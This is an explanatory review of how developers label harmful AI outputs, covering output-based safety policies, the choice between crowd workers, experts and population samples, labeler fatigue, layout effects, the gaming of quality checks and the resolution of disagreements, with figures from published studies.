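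OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used an AI model to grade the responses. GPT-5 gave safe responses to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, and to malicious prompts 10 points more often, but the two models also differed in many other ways. In a controlled comparison of models that differed only in safety training, safety also improved on dual-use prompts but declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity.

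GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers also compared the two models' responses to prompts about illegal activity, drawn from a sample of 2,000 prompts. They judged 90% of GPT-5's responses and 85% of o3's to be safe, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. They used their own judgment and did not see OpenAI's policy. Yuan and colleagues report average ratings but not how often reviewers agreed, so the results support the training method but don't show that judging outputs makes labels more consistent.

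Stated intent still matters under the new policy. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give him even general information that it would give anyone else. Anthropic's approach is similar. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it. Labelers should find this exception fairly easy to apply because they only have to notice what the user said.

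OpenAI has since gone back to judging the user, in a different form. It reports training a later model, GPT-6 Astra, to be more conservative about a wider range of dual-use risks when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The same reply could then be acceptable for one user and harmful for another, so labelers would need to know whether the user had been flagged.

### How much detail is dangerous

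Labelers who judge the output don't have to estimate how many askers are malicious, but they still have to estimate the added harm. In the household chemicals example, if the developer tells both labelers to assume 5 malicious askers in 1,000, they will both accept the reply. If the developer says 50, they will still disagree, because one expects 10 units of added harm from each malicious asker and the other expects 40.

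In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), labelers read the request for context but scored only the response. Scores of 5 or 6 were for partial or borderline help, 7 or 8 for clearly unsafe help that lacked full operational detail, and 9 or 10 for detailed instructions that someone could follow. Two people who agree that a response is incomplete may still disagree about whether the missing detail would keep anyone from using it.

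A general answer to a dual-use request can still be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written as a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request, and used an AI grader to judge the replies. For the dual-use requests, the grader marked as unsafe 58% of replies that stayed on the original topic but kept to a high level, 52% of direct answers, and only 19% of replies that first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that.

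These figures suggest that a lack of step-by-step instructions is a poor test of safety, because a general explanation can still reveal which weakness to exploit. They don't show that general answers are more dangerous than direct ones, since models may have answered directly when a request seemed mild.

The study also had four computer science students rate the harm in one model's replies from 0 to 3. A student's rating differed from the average of the other three by 0.56 points on replies to dual-use requests, compared with 0.27 for benign requests and 0.26 for malicious ones. The gap may be partly due to the scale, since harmless answers and plain refusals would both tend to get a 0. The students differed more over how harmful the replies were than over whether the requests were ambiguous. They confirmed that 97.8% of the dual-use requests in the dataset had both plausible benign and malicious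 uses.

Labels on requests can't replace labels on replies either. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five wordings of every dual-use request. In 25% of cases, the model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

A developer can make the remaining judgment more consistent by deciding in advance which details are unacceptable on each topic, consulting specialists where the danger is technical. For household chemicals, the developer might allow replies that name products to keep apart and explain why, but prohibit quantities or a procedure for producing gas. Labelers would then check for those details instead of estimating harm.

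Such a rule can miss a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking questions, unless labelers must also consider what the answers provide together. If the user spreads the questions over several accounts, "acceptable" may be the correct label for every reply, and the developer will need another way to detect the plan.

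## Choosing crowd workers, experts or a population sample

Specialists can decide in advance which details are dangerous, but someone still has to label thousands of outputs. A developer choosing these labelers has to consider who can recognize the harm and, separately, whose judgment should count.

Whether a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose of insulin is a medical fact, and asking 100 members of the public would add nothing to the opinion of one good doctor. If the chatbot instead tells a joke about a religion, most people can understand it, and a doctor has no special authority on whether the chatbot should tell it. The developer has to decide whether to go by the reactions of the general public, people who practice the religion, or the company's own policy staff.

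With prescriptive labeling, the written definition settles this in advance, and labelers only have to recognize the jokes it prohibits.

Crowd workers are cheap and easy to recruit. They suit harms that ordinary people can see, such as the injuries in Redwood's stories, but do badly when recognizing the harm takes special knowledge. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* warns that workers without proper training tend to look for keywords, which can lead them to label too much as hate speech.

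Experts can recognize harms that other people miss, and they know enough to help write the definition of harm. But they are expensive and scarce, so a project may rely on two or three people whose personal outlook then shapes every label. Their authority is also limited to their subject, so a toxicologist's judgment of a political joke carries no more weight than anyone else's.

A population sample is a group of people recruited for their mix of backgrounds, who usually give their own views. It can tell a developer how many people would object to an output and whether some groups object more. It doesn't help with the insulin dose, and it can also fail on the joke if the developer keeps only the majority verdict, because others may outvote the people the joke is about.

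### What labelers' backgrounds explain

The DICES dataset (2023) contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. For 990 of them, Aroyo and colleagues collected 60 to 70 labels each from people in the United States and India. For the other 350, they recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and race. Equal group sizes make comparisons between groups more precise, but the pool's average is not the average view of the American public.

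Agreement within groups differed, but the ranking depended on the statistic. By a standard measure of reliability, Latino labelers agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By the share of people who chose the most popular answer, white labelers agreed most and multiracial labelers least. The prevalence effect may explain the mismatch, since *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) cites a finding that white men were more likely than others to rate these conversations safe.

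Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences in belief from noise caused by careless labelers, poor task design or bad items. They discarded the work of 19 of the 123 Americans, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Someone who labels every conversation safe may not be reading them, or may believe that nothing a chatbot writes can do much harm.

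PluriHarms (2026) estimates more directly how much labelers' traits matter. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 62,612 requests at different levels of harm, then selected 150, aiming for 84% to be in the middle of the range. One hundred Americans rated all 150 from 0 to 100 and answered questions about their background, values and personality. The researchers fitted statistical models to see what predicted the ratings.

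| What the model used | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children | 27.3% |
| Labelers' traits | 2.3% |
| Labelers' traits and interactions among those traits | 6.9% |

People gave higher harm ratings if they had seen more toxic material online or used social media more often. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ratings. Race, income and religion did not predict ratings on their own, though race slightly affected how people responded to particular content, such as harm to children.

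Demographics can matter even though they explain only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Differences between prompts account for 27.3%, which no trait of a labeler can explain. Traits explain about 3% of the rest, or 9% with their interactions. A small share of the variation can also mean a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, and one trait that split the labelers into two equal groups accounted for the entire 2.3%. The groups' average ratings would then differ by about 9 points, enough to change the majority verdict on some prompts near a cutoff.

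The figures do show that traits are a poor guide to how any one person will label. Knowing someone's earlier answers helps more. When GPT-4.1 was given a person's ratings of 100 of the prompts, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the whole group's average ratings instead. People apparently differ in partly stable ways that a recruitment form doesn't capture. Some of the unexplained variation is also inconsistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues found in the same data.

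These findings apply to Americans judging requests, rather than AI replies, by their own values. The researchers deliberately chose prompts likely to divide people, so labelers would probably disagree less on ordinary prompts. A detailed definition would presumably also reduce the influence of personal traits.

Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared five AI models, all now old, with 112 of the people who labeled DICES. They measured the correlation between each labeler's verdicts and the share of people who called each conversation unsafe, where 1 is a perfect match.

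| Labels compared with the human average | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Median person | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| Average of three random people | 0.72 |

The averages from two random halves of the 112 people correlated at 0.95, so panels of 56 gave almost the same results.

People of the same race and gender differed widely in how closely their judgments matched GPT-4's. The standard deviation of the match was 0.107 across the whole pool and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups, so knowing a person's group generally did little to narrow the range. The pool was too small to show whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others. GPT-4 also could not predict which racial group would find a given conversation less safe, so developers should not use such a model in place of a group they failed to recruit.

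Some of the disagreements between GPT-4 and the human majority had little to do with who the labelers were. In 17 of the 27 conversations that GPT-4 accepted but most labelers called unsafe, the chatbot had given bland advice on a subject such as health, law or relationships. The labelers seem to have thought that a chatbot should not advise on these subjects at all. A developer would have to decide whether it should when defining "unsafe", because recruiting different labelers would only change which view the majority held.

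Written reasons can help developers tell a difference in values from a misunderstanding. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, had 637 people rate 1,000 images from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of AI-generated images made from adversarial prompts. The labelers left 5,372 optional comments. One labeler called a picture of red paint scary because most people would take it for blood. Others objected to distorted faces or to images that didn't match the prompt. A developer could not tell from the ratings alone whether someone had flagged a picture as dangerous or as badly drawn.

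The labelers also rated images as more harmful to other people than to themselves, and the gap varied between demographic groups. Instructions for a population sample should therefore specify whose harm to judge, or two groups may appear to hold different values when they have answered different questions. A third of the labelers left no comments, while 14% commented on more than 20 images each, so optional comments mainly reflect the views of people who comment often.

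### Comparing experts with crowd workers

A 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem used feminist and anti-racism activists as expert annotators but doesn't report how often they agreed with one another. It therefore can't establish that they agreed more than the crowd workers did. Researchers sometimes assume that experts do agree more, and *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites Waseem's study in support.

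*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) suggests that crowd workers can come close to an expert on hate speech if several of them label each item. An expert relabeled 120 German-language items from TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The average kappa between the expert and individual workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between workers.

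These percentages imply that the expert disagreed with the majority on 14 items, and that the crowd workers disagreed among themselves on at least 10 of those. For this kind of harm, a developer could have crowd workers label every item and send an expert only those on which the workers disagree. However, the study used only one expert, and another might have agreed with the crowd less often.

The gap was much larger in DICES, where an expert's label differed from the crowd majority's on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. If a developer had used the crowd's verdicts for adversarial training, about 105 conversations that its own experts considered failures would have been labeled acceptable in the data.

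This doesn't prove that the crowd failed to recognize the harm. The experts were Google staff who wrote labeling guidelines, and the policy covered matters that many people would not consider safety problems, such as engaging with controversial politics or promoting a brand. On TikTok, by contrast, the expert and the crowd answered the same two questions about hate speech. Better training might have closed much of the gap in DICES, but a short course would not teach crowd workers to judge an insulin dose.

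### Do experts agree with one another?

Physicians often disagree even when they judge a reply against a specific criterion. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians decided whether replies met criteria such as referring a user to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 29,511 of these cases, most of them judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5%. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met," they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.4.

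Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would not have reduced disagreement much. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on how a particular physician reacted to it. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

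Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers can therefore reduce some disagreement by giving physicians more information, but the benefit may be modest, since these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians did not agree more on cases within their apparent specialty, but that test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged.

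Agreement about mental health replies can vary considerably, even among clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) recruited three psychiatrists with different backgrounds. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, each rated 360 AI replies on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

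They disagreed most about whether replies made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because they rarely reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In interviews, one said they cared most about avoiding direct harm, another about keeping users engaged enough to seek help, and the third about whether a reply fitted the user's culture.

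Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements, but a developer can still choose one priority for a particular product. Asking raters a yes-or-no question about whether the reply said it came from an AI would have removed much of the dispute over limits. One psychiatrist's scores averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales, so the low correlations may also exaggerate the disagreement about harm, as kappa can when one label dominates.

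The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH to evaluate how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations after limited training and with a rubric that did not clearly distinguish the possible answers. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. Clinicians agreed far more in a later test.

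Bentley, Belli and colleagues then tested a revised version on 90 new conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). Six clinicians trained together and filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviors, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three of them rated each conversation, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. At least one of the three dissented on about 25% of the ratings, which means that two raters disagreed about 17% of the time on average.

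The form may not be the only cause of the fall from 57% to 17%, because Spring Health also changed the conversations, the clinicians and the training. All six clinicians worked for the company, which may have made their standards more alike than those of Jafari's psychiatrists. In 63 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, one clinician still chose "best practice" while the other chose "high potential for harm."

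People who aren't clinicians may be able to do some of this work if they have good criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The people who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement, though they apparently were not clinicians, since the paper lists using experts as a future improvement. A clinician would still have to check whether the verdicts they agreed on were right.

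Legal training doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three people with degrees in law or criminology judged whether tweets were hate speech that a court could punish. They disagreed about one tweet because one expert considered the political climate and an implied reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that expert labelers disagreed much more about posts the majority called hateful (average disagreement score 0.50) than about other posts (0.13).

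| Labelers | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | Mental health replies, on eight scales | Intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Physicians in HealthBench | Whether medical replies met a criterion | Kappa of about 0.4 |
| Crowd workers | Hate speech on TikTok | Average kappa of 0.47 |
| Six clinicians with a detailed form | Replies to users at risk of suicide | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 |

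The tasks and statistics differ too much to rank these groups by agreement. But reported agreement among experts is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than among crowd workers, so expertise alone does not produce agreement. Experts are worth hiring because they may notice a harm that others would miss.

### Sending each item to suitable labelers

A pilot can show which types of harm need different labelers. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the labelers' average Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. Scams are harder to recognize than pornography because a good one resembles an honest offer. They may also have been rarer, which would have lowered kappa.

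Ordinary labelers can usually tell whether a system refused to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but not whether any instructions it gave would work. They may be alarmed by a long list of useless steps and miss the danger in a short hint that solves an attacker's main problem. Specialists can judge both refusals and instructions, but their time is scarce, so other labelers should remove the plain refusals first.

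A developer can then route each item as follows:

1. If an untrained person could see the harm with the definition and context in hand, two crowd workers label the item. An expert on the policy decides if they disagree.
2. If recognizing the harm takes professional knowledge, two people with that knowledge label the item using a detailed form. Trained contractors can take over once a pilot shows that their labels match the professionals'.
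3. If the danger depends on whether technical instructions would work, two specialists in that field label the item.
4. If people understand the item but the definition doesn't say whether it is harmful, a population sample rates it. The developer uses the results to revise the definition, then has the item labeled under the new rule.

The costs in the table below are illustrative. PluriHarms paid crowd workers $15 an hour, and the median time to label a DICES conversation was two minutes, which gives $0.50 per label. We assume experts of every kind cost $150 an hour and need two minutes for most items and ten for technical instructions.

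| Type of item | Labelers | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, slurs, graphic violence | Two crowd workers | $1, plus $5 if an expert has to decide |
| Medical, suicide-related or legal replies | Two professionals | $10 |
| Biological or cyber instructions | Two specialists | $50 |
| Cases the definition doesn't settle | 100 people from a population sample | $50 |

Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs, with 8,700 in the first row, 1,000 in the second, 200 in the third and 100 in the fourth. If the crowd workers disagree on a fifth of their items, labeling costs about $42,000. Having two experts label everything would cost $108,000, and the 100 unsettled cases would still have no rule.

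The savings depend on sorting the items correctly. Diet advice to a teenager recovering from anorexia may look like an ordinary fitness question, so whoever sorts the items needs to see the whole conversation. An AI model can help, but it should not be allowed to clear items in the professional categories. In Bentley and colleagues' study, four older AI judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behavior that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm.

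Sending experts only the items that divide the crowd works for harms the crowd can recognize. When neither of two crowd workers knows that a drug combination is dangerous, they will agree that the reply is acceptable, and no expert will see it. The developer should therefore also send experts a random sample of the items on which crowd workers agreed. Checking 500 of them at $5 each would cost another $2,500.

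## Pay, time pressure and fatigue

A labeler who is paid by the item can double their hourly earnings by working twice as fast, which is a reason to skim.

People who are rushed or tired tend to take the same shortcuts, which lead to systematic errors, meaning errors that recur on the same kind of item. A few extra labels per item would outvote most random errors, which fall independently across similar items, but extra labelers who take the same shortcut may repeat a systematic error. If three labelers all stop reading a long reply after the second paragraph, they will all miss the dangerous advice in the last one and label the reply "acceptable."

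Each shortcut should push harm labels in a particular direction.

| Shortcut | Likely effect on harm labels |
|---|---|
| Skimming a long output | False negatives, when the harm is in a part nobody read |
| Defaulting to the common label | False negatives in ordinary traffic, but false positives in a batch of mostly successful attacks |
| Reacting to alarming words | False positives on quotations, fiction and technical terms |
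| Copying an AI model's answer | Whatever errors the model makes |
| Getting used to distressing material | False negatives |

### When harmful items are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans, where miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. People can still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they want more evidence before they report one. The low-prevalence effect is a change in people's behavior, unlike the prevalence effect on kappa, which is a property of the statistic.

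Extra labelers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students judged whether blood cells were cancerous. When only 10% were, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority of seven students appeared to do slightly worse. If three labelers are each right about a harmful item with probability p, and err independently, their majority is right with this probability:

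p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people judge independently and each catches fewer than half of harmful items, their majority vote catches fewer than one person would alone. For example, if each person catches 40% of harmful items, the majority catches only 35%.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. One in five of the images that needed labels showed a cancerous cell. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and people learned whether they had judged these correctly. When one in five of the images with known answers also showed a cancerous cell, people answering yes or no missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells. A vote of nine people still missed 28%, and image classifiers trained on those votes missed 24% on new images. When half of the images with known answers showed a cancerous cell, people missed fewer cancerous cells but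 raised more false alarms.

Other participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which the researchers corrected using the known answers:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and the known images determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, a stated 35% becomes 59%, which turns a "no" into a "yes." The researchers corrected each person's answers, averaged nine of them per image, and then corrected the averages too. Even when few of the known images were cancerous, this reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

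Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people whether researchers should be allowed to run each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In a similar experiment with colored dots, neither a warning nor payment for staying consistent prevented the shift.

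The direction seems to depend largely on feedback. People who are repeatedly told that "no" was correct learn that targets are rare, but those who get no feedback may start to doubt their standard. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found that novices and medical professionals who received feedback became more reluctant to say yes when cancerous cells were rare. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect. Novices who began with feedback stayed reluctant in the next block, even though half of its first 120 images showed cancerous cells.

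None of these experiments used harm labels, though judging research proposals is a similar task. They suggest that constant feedback on mostly harmless text may produce false negatives, while no feedback may produce false positives on borderline cases. The share of harmful items can also vary greatly within one project, as it did between Redwood's random snippets and its tool-assisted attacks. Mixing snippets and attacks in every batch would keep labelers from adopting a different standard for each.

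### Question order and page layout

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence from harm labeling in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five versions of a labeling page. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and each worker labeled up to 50 tweets.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
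| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks. A developer who lists many types of harm on one page may therefore get more "acceptable" labels than one who asks about each type separately.

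In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues cite, workers also labeled fewer tweets as hate speech when that question came second (39.3%) than when it came first (46.6%). The pattern for offensive language is less consistent. Workers who had already gone through all their tweets once labeled 54.4% offensive, compared with 59.0% for those who started with that question. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason, but workers may also have seen little point in calling a tweet offensive after calling it hateful.

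The experiment had no reference labels, so it shows that layout changes verdicts but not which layout produces fewer errors. Task design may also affect AI labelers. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs and found that their labels were reliable but sensitive to the design.

### Long sessions, deadlines and pay

*BanglaMemeX* (2026), a set of 3,000 Bengali memes, limited each labeler to about 40–50 memes a day, in blocks of 45–50 minutes with breaks. Labelers in a trial phase had said that beyond this number they paid less attention and found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. This evidence comes directly from people labeling harm, but it is self-reported and not a measured error rate.

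*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a different task, in which three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The researchers interpret this as a sign that two of the students were labeling without much thought.

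The evidence that the labelers were on autopilot is weak. Given the final mix of labels, an attentive person reading tweets in random order would give the same label about 1.6 times in a row on average. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. The researchers attribute the difference to schedules that drifted apart as exams approached. But the students may have been sitting together and talking when they labeled the 901 tweets, which would have inflated agreement in the early batches.

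Fatigue may matter less in short sessions. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), people identified dog breeds in images shown only briefly. Accuracy generally did not fall during the session, though it did for two people who saw each image for a tenth of a second.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested 307 people on an image-labeling task and found that clear rules and higher pay both improved accuracy but made the work take longer. A developer who raises pay while keeping a tight deadline may lose much of the benefit. The experiment doesn't show how much either change would improve labels of harmful AI outputs.

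Labelers clearly react to alarming words, but it is less clear that haste is the reason. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) reports that people sometimes wrongly labeled long sentences containing "MLK," the initials of Martin Luther King, as hate speech. Cisco's labelers made a similar mistake when they flagged a death threat with no identifiable target. Neither project varied how much time labelers had.

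### Copying an AI model's answer

Labelers can save effort by asking a chatbot for the answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model to write summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30%, and found that asking workers not to use AI, together with measures such as disabling copy-and-paste, roughly halved it. These estimates are old. AI use is also harder to detect in harm labeling, because a click on "acceptable" leaves no text to analyze.

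Some developers give labelers an AI model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers who assigned themes to quotes from community meetings. Without suggestions, the majority vote of five workers included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to 81–87%. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster.

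Showing annotators a model's suggestions also distorts any test that uses their labels. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 47 to 79 out of 100 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its answers. Expertise may offer little protection. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with a model on transcript topics rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

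The timing of an AI suggestion may matter more under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), hurried people overrelied on AI advice more often when they saw it before answering than after. Developers who want to use suggestions should therefore record the labeler's own verdict before showing any suggestion.

In adversarial training, copying a model's answers is most dangerous when labelers are confirming the classifier's failures, because a model with the same blind spot as the classifier will probably miss the harm too.

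### Exposure to distressing material

Repeated exposure to hateful text can make it seem less offensive. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. In the first survey, people who encountered more hate speech were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced. According to ISRA's summary of the research, *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, the experiment confirmed that exposure reduced sensitivity. The participants were not labelers, who have written rules and may get better at spotting hate speech with practice. If desensitization affects labelers, it should produce false negatives.

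*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found that professional moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Labelers who keep reading the same false claim may therefore start to mark it as acceptable, though prompts to think about accuracy protected the moderators from this effect.

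The work can also harm the people who do it, whether or not it affects their labels. *Trauma behind the algorithm* is an interview-based study of psychological harm among people who label and moderate violent content.

### Reported working conditions

In September 2025, The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* described people who rated output from Google's Gemini models for the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater had to flag violent and sexual material that the job description had not mentioned. She had dozens of tasks a day and about ten minutes for each. She suffered anxiety and panic attacks, and her employer provided no mental health support.

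According to a summary by AllMind, the time allowed per task fell from 30 minutes to as little as 10, and raters said content guidelines had become looser. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts their pay at $16 to $21 an hour. It also quotes Google's reply that ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models."

WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reported the same month that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Outlook Business' *Google's AI moderators fired for demanding better pay, trying to unionise* describes allegations that GlobalLogic replaced experienced raters, who had earned $28 to $32 an hour, with lower-paid workers. An organizer estimated in The Nation (2025) that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such contractors.

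These reports describe how workers were treated and don't give error rates for the labels. A ten-minute limit is enough time to read 2,400 words, so it may be generous for a short reply and far too tight for a medical answer that the rater has to research. When guidelines are loosened, a labeler who misses the change will keep applying the old rule, though the loosening doesn't itself make new labels wrong. Developers can't separate old labels from new ones unless they recorded when each label was given.

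### Checks and how labelers can game them

Developers can hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones. If only 2.4% of these hidden items are harmful, a labeler who marks everything acceptable will score 97.6%. Developers should therefore include many harmful items and score them separately from the harmless ones. A short entrance test is not enough. Redwood required labelers to get ten items in a row right, but someone who errs on 10% of items has a 35% chance of doing that.

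Labelers can defeat seeded items by sharing answers, or by learning to recognize the items and being careful only with those. Developers can make this harder by taking seeded items from real traffic and replacing them often. Easy items also fail to expose labelers who copy an AI's answers. Schroeder and colleagues included check questions with obvious answers, and people failed them about equally often with and without AI suggestions. Some seeded items should be outputs that popular AI models are known to misjudge, although a labeler who copies from a better model could still pass.

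Time per item shows which labelers answered too quickly to have read the text. A verdict on a 150-word reply after 10 seconds, for example, is suspicious. Otherwise, time is an uncertain guide to label quality. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that unusually fast or slow workers were less accurate, but Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between speed and agreement. Labelers can also leave the page open while they do something else, so the recorded time may include time they didn't spend on the item.

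To detect fatigue, developers can compare errors on seeded items early and late in a shift. Each labeler needs to see the items in a different random order, or a run of hard items near the end will look like fatigue. A developer needs about 430 seeded answers from each end of the shift, pooled across labelers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. The comparison can still miss fatigue if a labeler switches accounts to hide a long day or arrives already tired from another company's shift.

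Repeated items reveal labelers whose standard drifts or who answer carelessly, but labelers can pass this check by keeping notes, copying a model's consistent answers, or always choosing the same label. Paying for consistency gives them more reason to do this. *CRACKS* (2024), a project on images of underground faults, offered up to $20 in consistency bonuses on top of about $71 for labeling the whole set. In harm labeling, a person who marked everything acceptable would collect the full bonus unless the developer also required a minimum score on harmful seeded items.

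## Resolving conflicting labels

Even attentive labelers disagree about some items, so every project needs adjudication, a rule or procedure that turns conflicting labels into one reference label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that took the majority label, 27 that brought in people from outside the original pool of labelers, and eight that held meetings to resolve disagreements. Another nine discarded disputed items, which takes little effort but may remove the difficult cases a classifier needs to learn.

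### Majority vote

Usually an odd number of people label each item, and the most common label is kept. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that this assumes labelers are equally reliable and make random errors. Still, this method is often a strong baseline against more complex ones.

When the assumptions hold, voting removes most errors. If three labelers each err independently on 10% of items, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err:

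3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate therefore falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five labelers it falls to 0.9%.

Voting can't remove errors that everyone makes. Suppose all labelers mislabel the same 4% of items and each errs independently on 6.25% of the rest. Each labeler is then wrong on 10% of items, a majority of three on 5.1%, and a majority of five on 4.2%; adding more labelers can't bring the rate below 4%.

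### The most cautious label and Redwood's tie rules

A developer who fears false negatives can mark an output harmful if any labeler flags it. This assumes that false positives matter little and that labelers rarely flag by mistake.

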